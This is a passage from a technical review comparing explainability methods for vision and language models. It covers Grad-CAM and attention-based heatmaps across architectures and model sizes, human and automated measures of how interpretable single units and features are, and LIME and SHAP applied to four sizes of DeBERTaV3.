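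Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. Nishankar and colleagues describe a fixed set of 1,000 photographs, which should make about half the scores odd hundredths. But for the last five networks in the table, 53 of the 55 scores are even hundredths, such as 0.62 or 0.64. Samples of 50 photographs would produce even hundredths, and a score of 0.70 would then have a standard error of about 0.06. Several neighbouring ranks could be in the wrong order by chance, but Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55 is far too large to be due to chance.

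### Why the two CAM methods fail

Both methods start from the feature maps in a late layer of the network. A feature map Aᵏ is a coarse grid of activations, with one value Aᵏᵢⱼ for each location (i, j). Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score F over the map's Z locations:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

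heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ )

Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. In a network such as ResNet-50, which averages each map and feeds the averages to a linear classifier, the gradient is the same at every location, and αₖ is proportional to the weight the classifier gives that map.

EfficientViT also ends in a 7 by 7 grid of locations, which Grad-CAM can turn into a heatmap. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention, which mixes information from the whole picture into every location and flattens the final feature maps. To support this, they measured how much the strength of the final features varies across locations on 20 photographs. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B. EfficientViT's heatmaps still have a sharp peak, but it often falls in a corner or on the background.

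Flat features are a plausible cause. Global mixing alone can't be the cause, because ViT-B/16 also mixes information from the whole image and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 there. A direct test would change only a network's attention formula and retrain it, but this benchmark only tests existing networks.

Grad-CAM++ was designed as an improvement on Grad-CAM. It gives each location its own weight before combining the gradients:

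αᵏᵢⱼ = D₂ / ( 2·D₂ + Σₐᵦ Aᵏₐᵦ · D₃ )

Here D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to Aᵏᵢⱼ, and the sum runs over all locations (a, b) in the map. The weight of the map is the sum of its positive gradients, each multiplied by the αᵏᵢⱼ at its location.

The weight is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Suppose D₂ is 1. If the sum is 0, the weight is 1/2. If the sum is −1.9, the denominator is 0.1 and the weight is 10. If the sum is −2.1, the denominator is −0.1 and the weight is −10. A tiny change in the picture can therefore reverse a location's contribution and make it very large. Grad-CAM avoids this because it only averages gradients and never divides by a quantity that depends on the picture.

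According to Nishankar and colleagues, global attention drives the denominator towards zero because every patch influences the class score through the same softmax. The sum therefore has many terms of different signs, which can cancel the positive term 2·D₂. They argue that restricting attention to windows leaves few terms in the sum, so the denominator stays safely positive.

Their stability measurements fit this pattern. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in a heatmap when the picture changes slightly, so lower values are better. On ViT-B/16 it is 17.18 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. On MaxViT-S, which also has attention across the whole picture, the values are 1.74 and 0.29. On Swin-B the two methods are almost equal, at 0.206 and 0.204. In a second run on 100 photographs, a few extreme values dominated the average for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16. The median was 2.0, the mean 18.1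 and the worst case 523. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ produced a constant, unusable map for 78 of the 100 photographs.

The formula supports only part of the account. D₃ is the same for every term in the sum, so it factors out, leaving D₃ times the map's total activation. The sum therefore has as many terms in a windowed network as in a global one, contrary to the argument. The denominator can still pass through zero, but the type of attention could affect this only through the derivatives or the activations. The instability is well documented, but its cause remains a hypothesis because Nishankar and colleagues never measured the denominator.

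Scores also depend on the implementation. Grad-CAM's max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main run and 0.27 in the second run, which used different code. The choice of layer can also affect scores, and the benchmark uses each network's standard layer, with no search for a better one.

### Methods built for attention

Attention rollout tries to follow information through a transformer by multiplying its attention weights. For layer L with attention matrix A_L, averaged over the heads, it computes

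R_L = ½ · (A_L + I) · R_(L−1), starting from R₀ = I.

The identity matrix I represents the part of each token that skips attention unchanged. After the last layer, the row for the class token gives the heatmap. Rollout doesn't take into account which class the network chose, so it produces the same map for every class.

On ViT-B/16, rollout is the most stable method in the benchmark, with a max-sensitivity of 0.09, but it scores only 0.64 in the pointing game, barely better than choosing a random point. Its maps are nearly flat, so they change little when the image does. Stability alone is therefore a poor guide to quality.

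AttnLRP extends LRP to attention. Wherever the network multiplies two matrices, such as attention weights and token contents, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them. It approximates the softmax as linear around the current input. It scores 0.83 on ViT-B/16, behind Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad.

The benchmark does not show whether either method's rank transfers. Rollout needs a class token, which the other transformers in the benchmark lack, and the published AttnLRP rules do not cover their forms of attention. Nishankar and colleagues left the AttnLRP cells for these models empty because a generic substitute would no longer be AttnLRP.

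### How the measure changes the verdict

The pointing game is an easy test. The rectangles cover 59% of the picture on average and usually lie near the centre, so any compact map with a central peak does well. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods score 0.92 or more, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Grad-CAM especially benefits on Swin-B and MaxViT-S, where it enlarges a 7-by-7 grid into blocks 32 pixels wide, because a broad blob on the object is enough for a perfect score.

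Nishankar and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter version, which uses the exact outline and the whole heatmap:

score = (sum of heatmap values inside the outline) / (sum of all heatmap values)

This score is the share of a heatmap's total that lies on the object. A random map scores 0.18, because the object fills 18% of the picture on average. None of the six methods tested scored above 0.60 on any network. Grad-CAM's perfect scores on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2 fall to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55 on this measure, so 40% to 49% of each map's total lies off the object.

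Most of Grad-CAM's lead disappears too. VarGrad ties with it on two networks and beats it on three, including EfficientViT-B2, where VarGrad scores 0.57 and Grad-CAM scores 0.27. Grad-CAM keeps a clear lead of 0.12 to 0.16 on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S, so it remains a reasonable choice for those networks.

The stricter measure also changes the answer about transfer. The following correlations, calculated from the published scores, compare the ranking of the same six methods on ResNet-50 with their ranking on each other network:

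| Network compared with ResNet-50 | Pointing game | Share inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Swin-B | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

With the stricter measure, the ranking of the six methods on ResNet-50 predicts their ranking quite well on five of the seven other networks, but not at all on the two with linear attention. The exact figures are rough because there are only six methods and rounded scores create some ties. The contrast is still clear, and it does not fit a general claim that rankings do not transfer from convolutional networks to transformers.

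Tests of faithfulness itself are less informative. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation, across many random sets of pixels, between the sum of a set's heatmap values and the change in the output when those pixels are changed. Nishankar and colleagues used sets of 224 pixels and 20 repetitions per picture. Each method's average score on each network lies between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single pictures have a standard deviation of about 0.23.

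A Friedman test of whether the methods' rankings are more consistent across the eight networks than chance would produce gives p = 0.57, so the measure can't separate the methods. One likely reason is that 224 pixels are less than 0.5% of a 50,176-pixel picture, so the output may hardly react. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings and did not try larger sets.

A related measure, the faithfulness estimate, separates the methods somewhat better (p = 0.011, or 0.055 after correction for testing five measures). But its scores change sign between networks. Grad-CAM, for example, scores 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The benchmark's evidence about transfer is therefore strong for heatmap location but weak for faithfulness.

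### The apparent conflict with LATEC

Klein and colleagues mainly measured faithfulness in their benchmark LATEC, which covers 17 methods and 20 measures on photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space). For each kind of data, they tested two convolutional networks and one transformer. They found that the ranks of most methods did not differ substantially between the two kinds of network, except for the CAM methods and LRP.

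The two studies compare quite different things, even on photographs:

| | Nishankar and colleagues | Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 |
| Transformers | Seven, with several kinds of attention | DeiT, which has global attention |
| Pictures | ImageNet-S | ImageNet, retina scans, aerial and satellite images |
| Main measures | Location of the heatmap | 11 of faithfulness, 6 of robustness, 3 of complexity |
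| Rankings compared | One network and one measure at a time | Averages over measures and datasets |

Averaging makes rankings look more stable because chance differences and the quirks of single measures partly cancel out. It is appropriate for judging whether a method tends to do well on transformers, but it removes variation that still affects someone using one particular network for one purpose. LATEC also contains no network with linear attention, so it could not have detected Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT.

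In LATEC's tables for photographs, the 14 methods that run on both convolutional networks and transformers have average ranks that correlate between the two at 0.72 for faithfulness but only 0.35 for robustness. Much of the disagreement comes from the three CAM methods and LRP, and without them the correlations rise to 0.84 and 0.90. For faithfulness, Grad-CAM++ ranks about fourth of 14 methods on convolutional networks but fourteenth of 17 on the transformer. It also does much worse on ViT-B/16 in the later benchmark.

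Klein and colleagues suggest that the last layers of different networks capture different things, which would affect any method that uses only those layers. They recommend averaging the maps over several layers, although this makes the heatmaps less sharply localized. The LRP comparison between convolutional networks and transformers is not quite fair, because they had to use different propagation rules on transformers, so the method changed along with the network.

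The studies seem to contradict each other about GradientSHAP, which Klein and colleagues call Expected Gradients. Klein and colleagues find it among the best methods for both faithfulness and robustness, and recommend it as a first choice. Nishankar and colleagues find it to be one of two methods significantly less stable than the top method, RISE. Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies measure stability. Nishankar and colleagues use only max-sensitivity, and on that measure Klein and colleagues' benchmark, LATEC, also ranks the method only seventh of 17. It places high overall in LATEC because it ranks first on each of three other stability measures.

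Attention rollout's ranking can depend heavily on the measure used. In LATEC, it ranks second of 17 methods for faithfulness on ROAD, a deletion test that fills in missing pixels from their neighbours, but last on faithfulness correlation. Klein and colleagues found that such disagreement was especially strong for attention-based methods.

The remaining conflict between the two studies is modest. Both find that CAM methods transfer badly and that the other methods keep much of their order. The nine non-CAM methods in one benchmark have a mean correlation of 0.60, and the ten in the other have 0.84 to 0.90. The averaging in LATEC would produce a gap in that direction even if the methods behaved identically in both benchmarks.

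### From architecture to size

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of size. Nishankar and colleagues concede that they matched networks by general class, not by parameter count, so their design cannot separate architecture from capacity. Their only pair from one family is EfficientViT-B1 (9M parameters) and EfficientViT-B2 (24M). The pointing-game rankings of methods on these two networks correlate at 0.67, well above the average of 0.35, mainly because the two CAM methods come last on each network. Even the largest network in their benchmark, at 88M parameters, is small by current standards.

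In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) come much closer to testing the effect of model size. They compared seven methods on four OpenCLIP vision transformers, all trained to match pictures with captions from the same large collection. The smallest, ViT-B/16, has 150M parameters and the largest, ViT-bigG/14, has 2.5B. They ran the deletion test in both orders on the 50,000-picture ImageNet validation set, erasing up to 90% of each picture and averaging the network's accuracy across the stages of erasure.

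Each value in the table is the average accuracy when the least relevant parts of the image are erased first, minus the average accuracy when the most relevant parts are erased first. Values are in percentage points, for heatmaps of the correct class, and higher is better. Zero means the heatmap's order is no better than its reverse, and a negative value means it is worse.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
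|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 38.3 | 39.3 | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| TextSpan | 38.6 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 43.9 |
| CheferCAM | 31.6 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Raw attention | 26.7 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.4 | 24.4 | 4.6 | −15.3 |
| Attention rollout | 21.3 | 11.0 | 16.5 | −10.3 |
| AttentionCAM | 5.6 | 14.8 | 15.1 | 15.5 |

LeGrad, the method the paper introduces, sums the gradient with respect to the attention weights over the layers. TextSpan measures how much each patch's features point in the direction of a text description. CheferCAM and AttentionCAM combine attention weights with gradients.

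The ranking of methods transfers well from 150M to 2.5B parameters. The rank correlation between the smallest and largest networks is 0.89 when the least relevant parts are erased first and 0.86 when the most relevant are erased first. The same four methods lead on both networks, so the best method on the small one is also a good choice for the large one.

Some of the scores do not transfer. Grad-CAM and rollout work tolerably on ViT-B/16 but become misleading on ViT-bigG/14, where erasing the parts of an image they rate unimportant does more damage than erasing those they rate important. The rank correlation is still high because both methods already ranked in the lower half on the smaller model. Model size may not directly cause Grad-CAM's decline, since its results depend heavily on which layer it uses. Bousselham and colleagues chose the eighth layer for ViT-B/16 by trial, and the right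 layer can differ in a deeper network.

The best number of layers to use in LeGrad also depends on model size. On ViT-B/16, LeGrad does best in the erasure test when it uses only a few of the last layers, while on ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 it needs more. With a layer count tuned on the small model, it would therefore score below its best on the large ones.

In a second test, Bousselham and colleagues checked whether heatmaps locate named objects in pictures from OpenImagesV7. LeGrad's score changed little with size, from 48.4 on ViT-B/16 to 46.5 on ViT-H/14. It fell to 25.4 on SigLIP-B/16, which is similar in size to ViT-B/16 but combines its patches differently at the end. SigLIP was also trained differently, so the architecture may not explain the whole drop. Still, switching to another type of network of similar size lowered the score far more than moving to a network several times larger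 in the same family.

### Vision-language models

The largest models with published heatmap comparisons combine a vision network with a language model and give written answers to questions about pictures. Each word of the answer depends on both the picture and the preceding text, which makes it harder to explain. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, tested heatmaps for single words in three model families, LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL. Their own method came first in all three, which is some evidence that the best method for one family is also the best for others, although the method's designers ran the tests.

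Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, compared 11 existing methods on six models of 3B to 12B parameters. They wanted to know which part of an X-ray a model really relies on, so they built a test set in four steps:

1. Ask the model whether an X-ray shows a certain finding, in a region that experts have marked, and keep only correct answers.
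2. Use an image editor to remove the finding from the marked region, and keep only cases in which the model changes its answer.
3. Edit everything outside the region instead, and keep only cases in which the answer stays the same.
4. Compare each heatmap with the marked region on the original X-ray.

The second and third steps address the weakness of the pointing game by showing that the model's answer depends on the region. They are also so strict that, for direct yes-or-no answers, only 1,880 cases remain across all six models, and each model has its own set.

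None of the 11 methods does well. The score is the overlap between the heatmap's boxes and the marked region, divided by the total area they cover. On the largest group of cases, gradient-weighted attention leads the existing methods with 39%, followed closely by a method that prompts the model to name the region and by Grad-CAM with 34%. Occlusion reaches 22%, Integrated Gradients 12% and attention rollout 3%.

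The top score is misleading in much the same way as a perfect score in the pointing game. The boxes behind it cover 99.9% of the marked area, but only 39% of what they cover is relevant, as would happen if one boxed almost the whole X-ray. Covering everything scores well in this group because the marked regions are large.

The rule for turning heatmaps into boxes also affects how the methods rank. With a fixed threshold, Occlusion averaged 20% over all three groups of cases and Integrated Gradients 13%. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold for each method and model, both reached about 26%, with Integrated Gradients slightly ahead.

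These averages over six models cannot show whether the ranking changes between 3B and 12B parameters. A separate test on Lingshu-7B, a medical model built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, suggests that the ranking varies between models. On the same group of X-rays, Occlusion scores 24% and Grad-CAM 9%, the reverse of their order in the six-model average. The test cases within that group differ between models, so the reversal may come partly from the X-rays used.

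Xiong and colleagues report results by model for their own method, MedFocus, which blanks out one anatomical region at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. When the models reason step by step, MedFocus scores higher on the larger model in five of six comparisons within the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 families. The pattern is less regular for direct answers, where MedFocus scores higher on Qwen2.5-VL-3B than on the 7B version in two of the three groups of cases. Some of these groups contain only 30 to 60 cases, too few to establish a trend with model size.

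## Whether people understand single units better in larger vision models

A heatmap explains a network's answer to one picture, while other methods try to explain the network's parts, starting with what makes a single unit respond. In a convolutional network, a unit is the output of one filter, averaged over all positions in the picture. In a vision transformer, it is one neuron in the layers that process each token separately. People who understand a unit should be able to predict which new pictures will activate it. Researchers can check those predictions against the real activations, so the test measures more than how convincing an explanation looks.

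There were reasons to expect single units to be easier to understand in larger vision models. When a network represents more features than it has units, which is known as superposition, single units may respond to several unrelated things. A larger network has more units to spread its features over. Models trained on more pictures also make decisions that are more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger models or more training pictures make units easier to understand.

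### The guessing task

They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The participants did not need to know anything about neural networks. One trial went like this:

1. On the right of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly. On the left are nine that activate it least.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other does not.
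3. The participant picks the photograph that better matches the images on the right, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows whether the choice was right.

A unit's score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 0.5. A model's score is the average over its units. Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 people took part and completed 133,310 trials, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

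### Nine models

The models ranged from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014 with 6.8M parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89M. They allow several comparisons:

| What differs | Models |
|---|---|
| Width, depth and general design | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ViT-B/32 (transformer), ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) |
| About 1 million or 400 million training pictures | ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 and CLIP ViT-B/32 |
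| Training to resist deliberately misleading inputs | ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 |

With photographs as reference images, participants were right about 80% of the time on every model. ResNet-50 scored 83%, for example, and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Neither model size nor dataset size improved the score, and no model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from about 60% to 85%, and did not predict the score either.

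Most differences between models were not statistically significant, but this does not mean the models are equal. Before the main experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a gap of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and they chose the number of units accordingly. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from model size, but it could easily miss a benefit of two or three points.

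The range of sizes is also narrow, with the largest model only 13 times the size of the smallest. The closest thing to a pure size comparison is between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, which has the same depth but wider layers and about 69M parameters instead of 25M. There was no practically relevant difference in how well people understood single units in the two models. The dataset comparisons isolate the effect of the dataset less well, because the CLIP models learned to match pictures with captions while the others learned to predict labels.

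Training did affect where the clearest units were. In CLIP ViT-B/32, later layers tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between a layer's position and its score. The correlation was only 0.26 in the ordinary ViT-B/32. It was also higher in the CLIP ResNet-50 (0.39) than in the ordinary ResNet-50 (0.16). A rule such as "look in the late layers" may therefore not transfer even between two networks of the same design and size.

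The 80% figure also comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs are taken from the extremes of the unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 by using less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply even when the strongly activating photograph was still at the 99th percentile. People had learned what activates a unit most, but much less about how it responds to other photographs.

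### Photographs against synthetic images

Photographs that strongly activate a unit may not show which feature it responds to. If a unit responds to feathers, some of these photographs will show birds, which also have beaks and claws. Feature visualisation tries to avoid this by generating an image for the unit. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation (gradient ascent). When it generates a set of images, an extra term keeps them different from one another, in case the unit responds to several things.

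Researchers had mostly tuned this method on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that the fixed settings did not work well on other models. The best values could differ even between two units in the same layer, so they searched for the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit and stopped the ascent when the gradients levelled off. They left out the two vision transformers because they knew of no sound way to generate such images for those models.

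On all seven models they tested, photographs helped people more than synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues had already found this on GoogLeNet in 2021, so the ranking transferred from that small network to six others, up to ConvNeXt-B. If chance decided the order on each network, all seven would agree one time in 64. Duan and colleagues found much less agreement between heatmap rankings, but they ranked eight methods with similar scores, which is harder than ranking two with a large gap between them.

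The type of explanation did affect how the models compared. With synthetic images, Robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than every other model except GoogLeNet, an advantage it did not have with photographs. More accurate models also tended to score lower with synthetic images. For individual units, scores from the two types of explanation agreed only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.46 depending on the model. People may therefore understand a unit from photographs but not from synthetic images alone.

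### Replacing the participants with a formula

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgments of how similar two images look. Write E⁺ for the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ for the weakly activating ones. For a new photograph q, s(q, E) is its average similarity to the images in a set E. The score then compares the two sets:

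Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The probability of a correct choice between the strongly activating photograph q⁺ and the weakly activating q⁻ is

p = σ( α · [ Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant α sets how confident the choices are, and they fitted it on 5% of the units that people had scored. If both photographs resemble the two sets equally, p is 0.5. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 trials for the same unit.

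The MIS matches human answers well. Its correlation with human scores for single units is 0.80, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The correlation for averages over models is 0.98, but it covers 14 conditions, including two models tested at several levels of difficulty, which spreads out the scores and makes a high correlation easier to reach. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also ran a stronger check on new units from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network, then tested them on 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-MIS units and worst on the low-MIS units, with randomly chosen units in between.

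They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores ran from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. The best units scored about equally well in most models, and much of the difference between models came from the worst units. Some models had many units that scored only slightly above 0.5, which people would find almost impossible to understand. Someone who looks only at the clearest units of a low-scoring model could therefore conclude that it is as easy to understand as GoogLeNet.

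More accurate models had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6. This correlation is with accuracy, not the number of parameters, and the score can change even when a network's size is fixed. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a single ResNet-50 and computed its MIS after every pass through the data. The score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined for the rest of training as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

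Layer width had a more favourable effect. Convolutional and linear layers that were wide relative to the rest of their network tended to have higher scores, as expected from the superposition argument. The relationship was weaker for batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations. It may also reflect other properties that vary with width, such as a layer's depth.

### Whether a single unit is the right thing to score

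All these results rest on the assumption that single units are sensible things to explain. If a network spreads each feature over many units, the units may be confusing even though the features are clear, and comparing units would miss any improvement in the features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that single neurons are a poor basis for explaining even AlexNet, a network from 2012, so the problem is not specific to recent or very large models.

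Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested the objection on people. They took 80 units each from ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each unit, they collected the 300 pictures that activated it most and broke down its layer's activations into ten directions, each a weighted combination of units. They then matched the unit with the direction that was most often the strongest on those pictures. Participants did the guessing task for either the unit or its matching direction.

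They also corrected a flaw in the task. If the images on the right show fish and those on the left show dogs, participants can choose the photograph with a fish without understanding the unit. The second and third experiments therefore used similar categories of images on the left and right.

| Experiment | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
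| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People understood directions better than units in all three experiments. The directions were at least as important as the units to the networks' answers, so the gain did not come from picking features the networks barely use. ResNet-50 was significantly better than the other network when people judged directions, though the two were about equal on units. Comparing models only by their units can therefore miss a real difference in how well people understand them.

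That difference does not favour the larger network, VGG16, which has about 138M parameters, more than five times as many as ResNet-50. The two networks also differ greatly in architecture, so the result does not show that smaller networks are easier to understand. The result supports the objection to scoring single units, but it is not evidence that choosing better features would show an advantage for larger networks.

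Another weakness of the guessing task is that people can beat chance without seeing strongly activating reference images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced those images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, probably because they could still rule out the photograph that resembled the images on the left.

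Subtracting these baselines from the original scores reverses the order of the two models. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the original ranking was wrong. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve on its baseline. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives about 57% for both models. The safest reading is that this experiment does not show a difference between them, which fits the original finding of no practical difference.

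The automated score may also reflect the shortcut. Its formula scores a trial higher when the wrong photograph looks like the weakly activating images, even if the right one barely resembles the strongly activating ones. Close agreement with human answers doesn't rule this out, since people could use the same shortcut.

### SAE features in newer transformers

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced single units with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which represent a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that activated it, and heatmaps showing where it responded. Instead of the guessing task, some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, while others described the feature.

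A click's score depends on the heatmap value at that point, scaled so that 50 corresponds to the average activation. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people and six vision transformers:

| Model | Training | Clicks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
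| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The first two rows show two sizes of one design, with about 22M and 86M parameters. The larger model scores 5.7 points higher on clicks and slightly higher on agreement. The two are equal on a third measure, how well descriptions match the pictures. This is the most direct evidence that size might help, but it comes from one pair of models. The larger model's SAE also had twice as many features, and a larger share of them reappeared when the researchers trained a second SAE from a different random start (80% against 65%).

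The other four models are roughly the size of ViT-B/16, yet they score 6 to 15 points lower on clicks. Training therefore made at least as much difference as a fourfold change in size. People's confidence was a poor guide to these differences, since they felt surest about DINOv2, which came last on both measures in the table.

These scores depend on the heatmaps being right, and heatmap methods can behave differently from one model to another. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against a second heatmap method, ViT-B/16 stayed first, 4.6 points ahead of ViT-S/16. But ViT-S/16 dropped from second place to fourth, so its lead over CLIP and DINOv3 is less certain. Colin and colleagues leave open what happens in models larger than ViT-B.

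An automated score for SAE features would make it easier to test much larger models. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built one that uses a language model to infer what a feature responds to from captions of image patches, then predict its activation on other patches. They checked the score in a user study and compared it with the usual measures of SAE quality, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations and how few features it uses at once. Those measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another, so better reconstruction in a larger model would not be evidence that people can understand its features.

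## Word-importance explanations in language models of different sizes

Attribution methods for text score each word or token, much as a heatmap scores pixels. Comparing model sizes is usually easier with language model families than with image networks, but deletion scores depend on the model as well as the explanation.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on models of any size or design. LIME explains one prediction in four steps:

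1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the original answer.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the full text.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the words that are present. The weight of each word in this linear model is its score.

Let z be a list of ones and zeros that shows which words a copy keeps, f(z) the model's output for that copy, and π(z) the copy's weight. LIME then chooses the constant φ₀ and the word scores φ that minimise

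Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − φ₀ − φ·z ]², summed over the copies.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A word's score is the change in the model's output when the word is added, averaged over all orders in which the words could be added. Suppose a model puts the chance that a review is positive at 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". Adding "not" changes the output by −0.1 if it comes first and by −0.8 if it comes after "good", so its score is −0.45. "Good" scores 0.05, the average of +0.4 and −0.3. The two scores add up to −0.4, the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty one.

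The number of word combinations doubles with each extra word, so the common version, KernelSHAP, estimates these values from a sample. It follows LIME's procedure but gives a copy that keeps k of n words the weight

π = (n − 1) / ( C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Copies that keep almost everything or almost nothing count most.

With either method, one number per word can hide how words interact. The score of 0.05 for "good" makes the word look irrelevant, although it has a large effect in both orders.

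### Four sizes of DeBERTaV3

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of model size within one family in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*. They applied LIME to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a transformer for classifying text, with 22M to 304M parameters. Two of their datasets, MNLI and e-SNLI, are for natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The third, CoS-e, has commonsense questions with five possible answers.

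In e-SNLI and CoS-e, people marked the words that justify the correct answer. LIME's agreement with them is the number of words that both selected, divided by the number that either selected. The deletion score combines the drops in probability after removing the top 10%, 30% and 50% of words. Both scores are averages over 100 examples per dataset.

| Model | e-SNLI accuracy | Agreement | Deletion | CoS-e accuracy | Agreement | Deletion |
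|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 92.0% | 0.282 | 0.726 | 33.1% | 0.233 | 0.304 |
| Small | 92.2% | 0.259 | 0.724 | 33.6% | 0.231 | 0.316 |
| Base | 93.1% | 0.254 | 0.764 | 35.9% | 0.235 | 0.356 |
| Large | 93.2% | 0.256 | 0.778 | 37.8% | 0.230 | 0.391 |

Larger models performed better, but LIME's explanations of them did not agree more closely with the words people marked. Heyen and colleagues infer that the explanations and the models' internal processes are somewhat misaligned as size increases. This follows only if more accurate models rely more on the words people mark, which the experiment did not test. A larger model might improve by using other words, and a faithful explanation would then show those words. Accuracy on e-SNLI also rose by only 1.2 points, so a real link between accuracy and reliance on the words people mark might not show up.

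Later evidence also counts against the inference. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether explanations' agreement with people correlated with a measure of their faithfulness on e-SNLI, for three language models with 1.5B to 7B parameters. The correlations were all below 0.04, in samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14. Agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful at any of these sizes.

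The deletion scores contradict the inference, since the largest model has the highest score on all three datasets. The rise from the smallest model to the largest is about three standard errors on CoS-e, less than two on e-SNLI, and about one on MNLI, where the score goes from 0.785 to 0.823. Heyen and colleagues notice the contradiction and question the deletion test. Removing words from a pair of unrelated sentences usually leaves another pair of unrelated sentences, so the prediction may not change even if the explanation is right.

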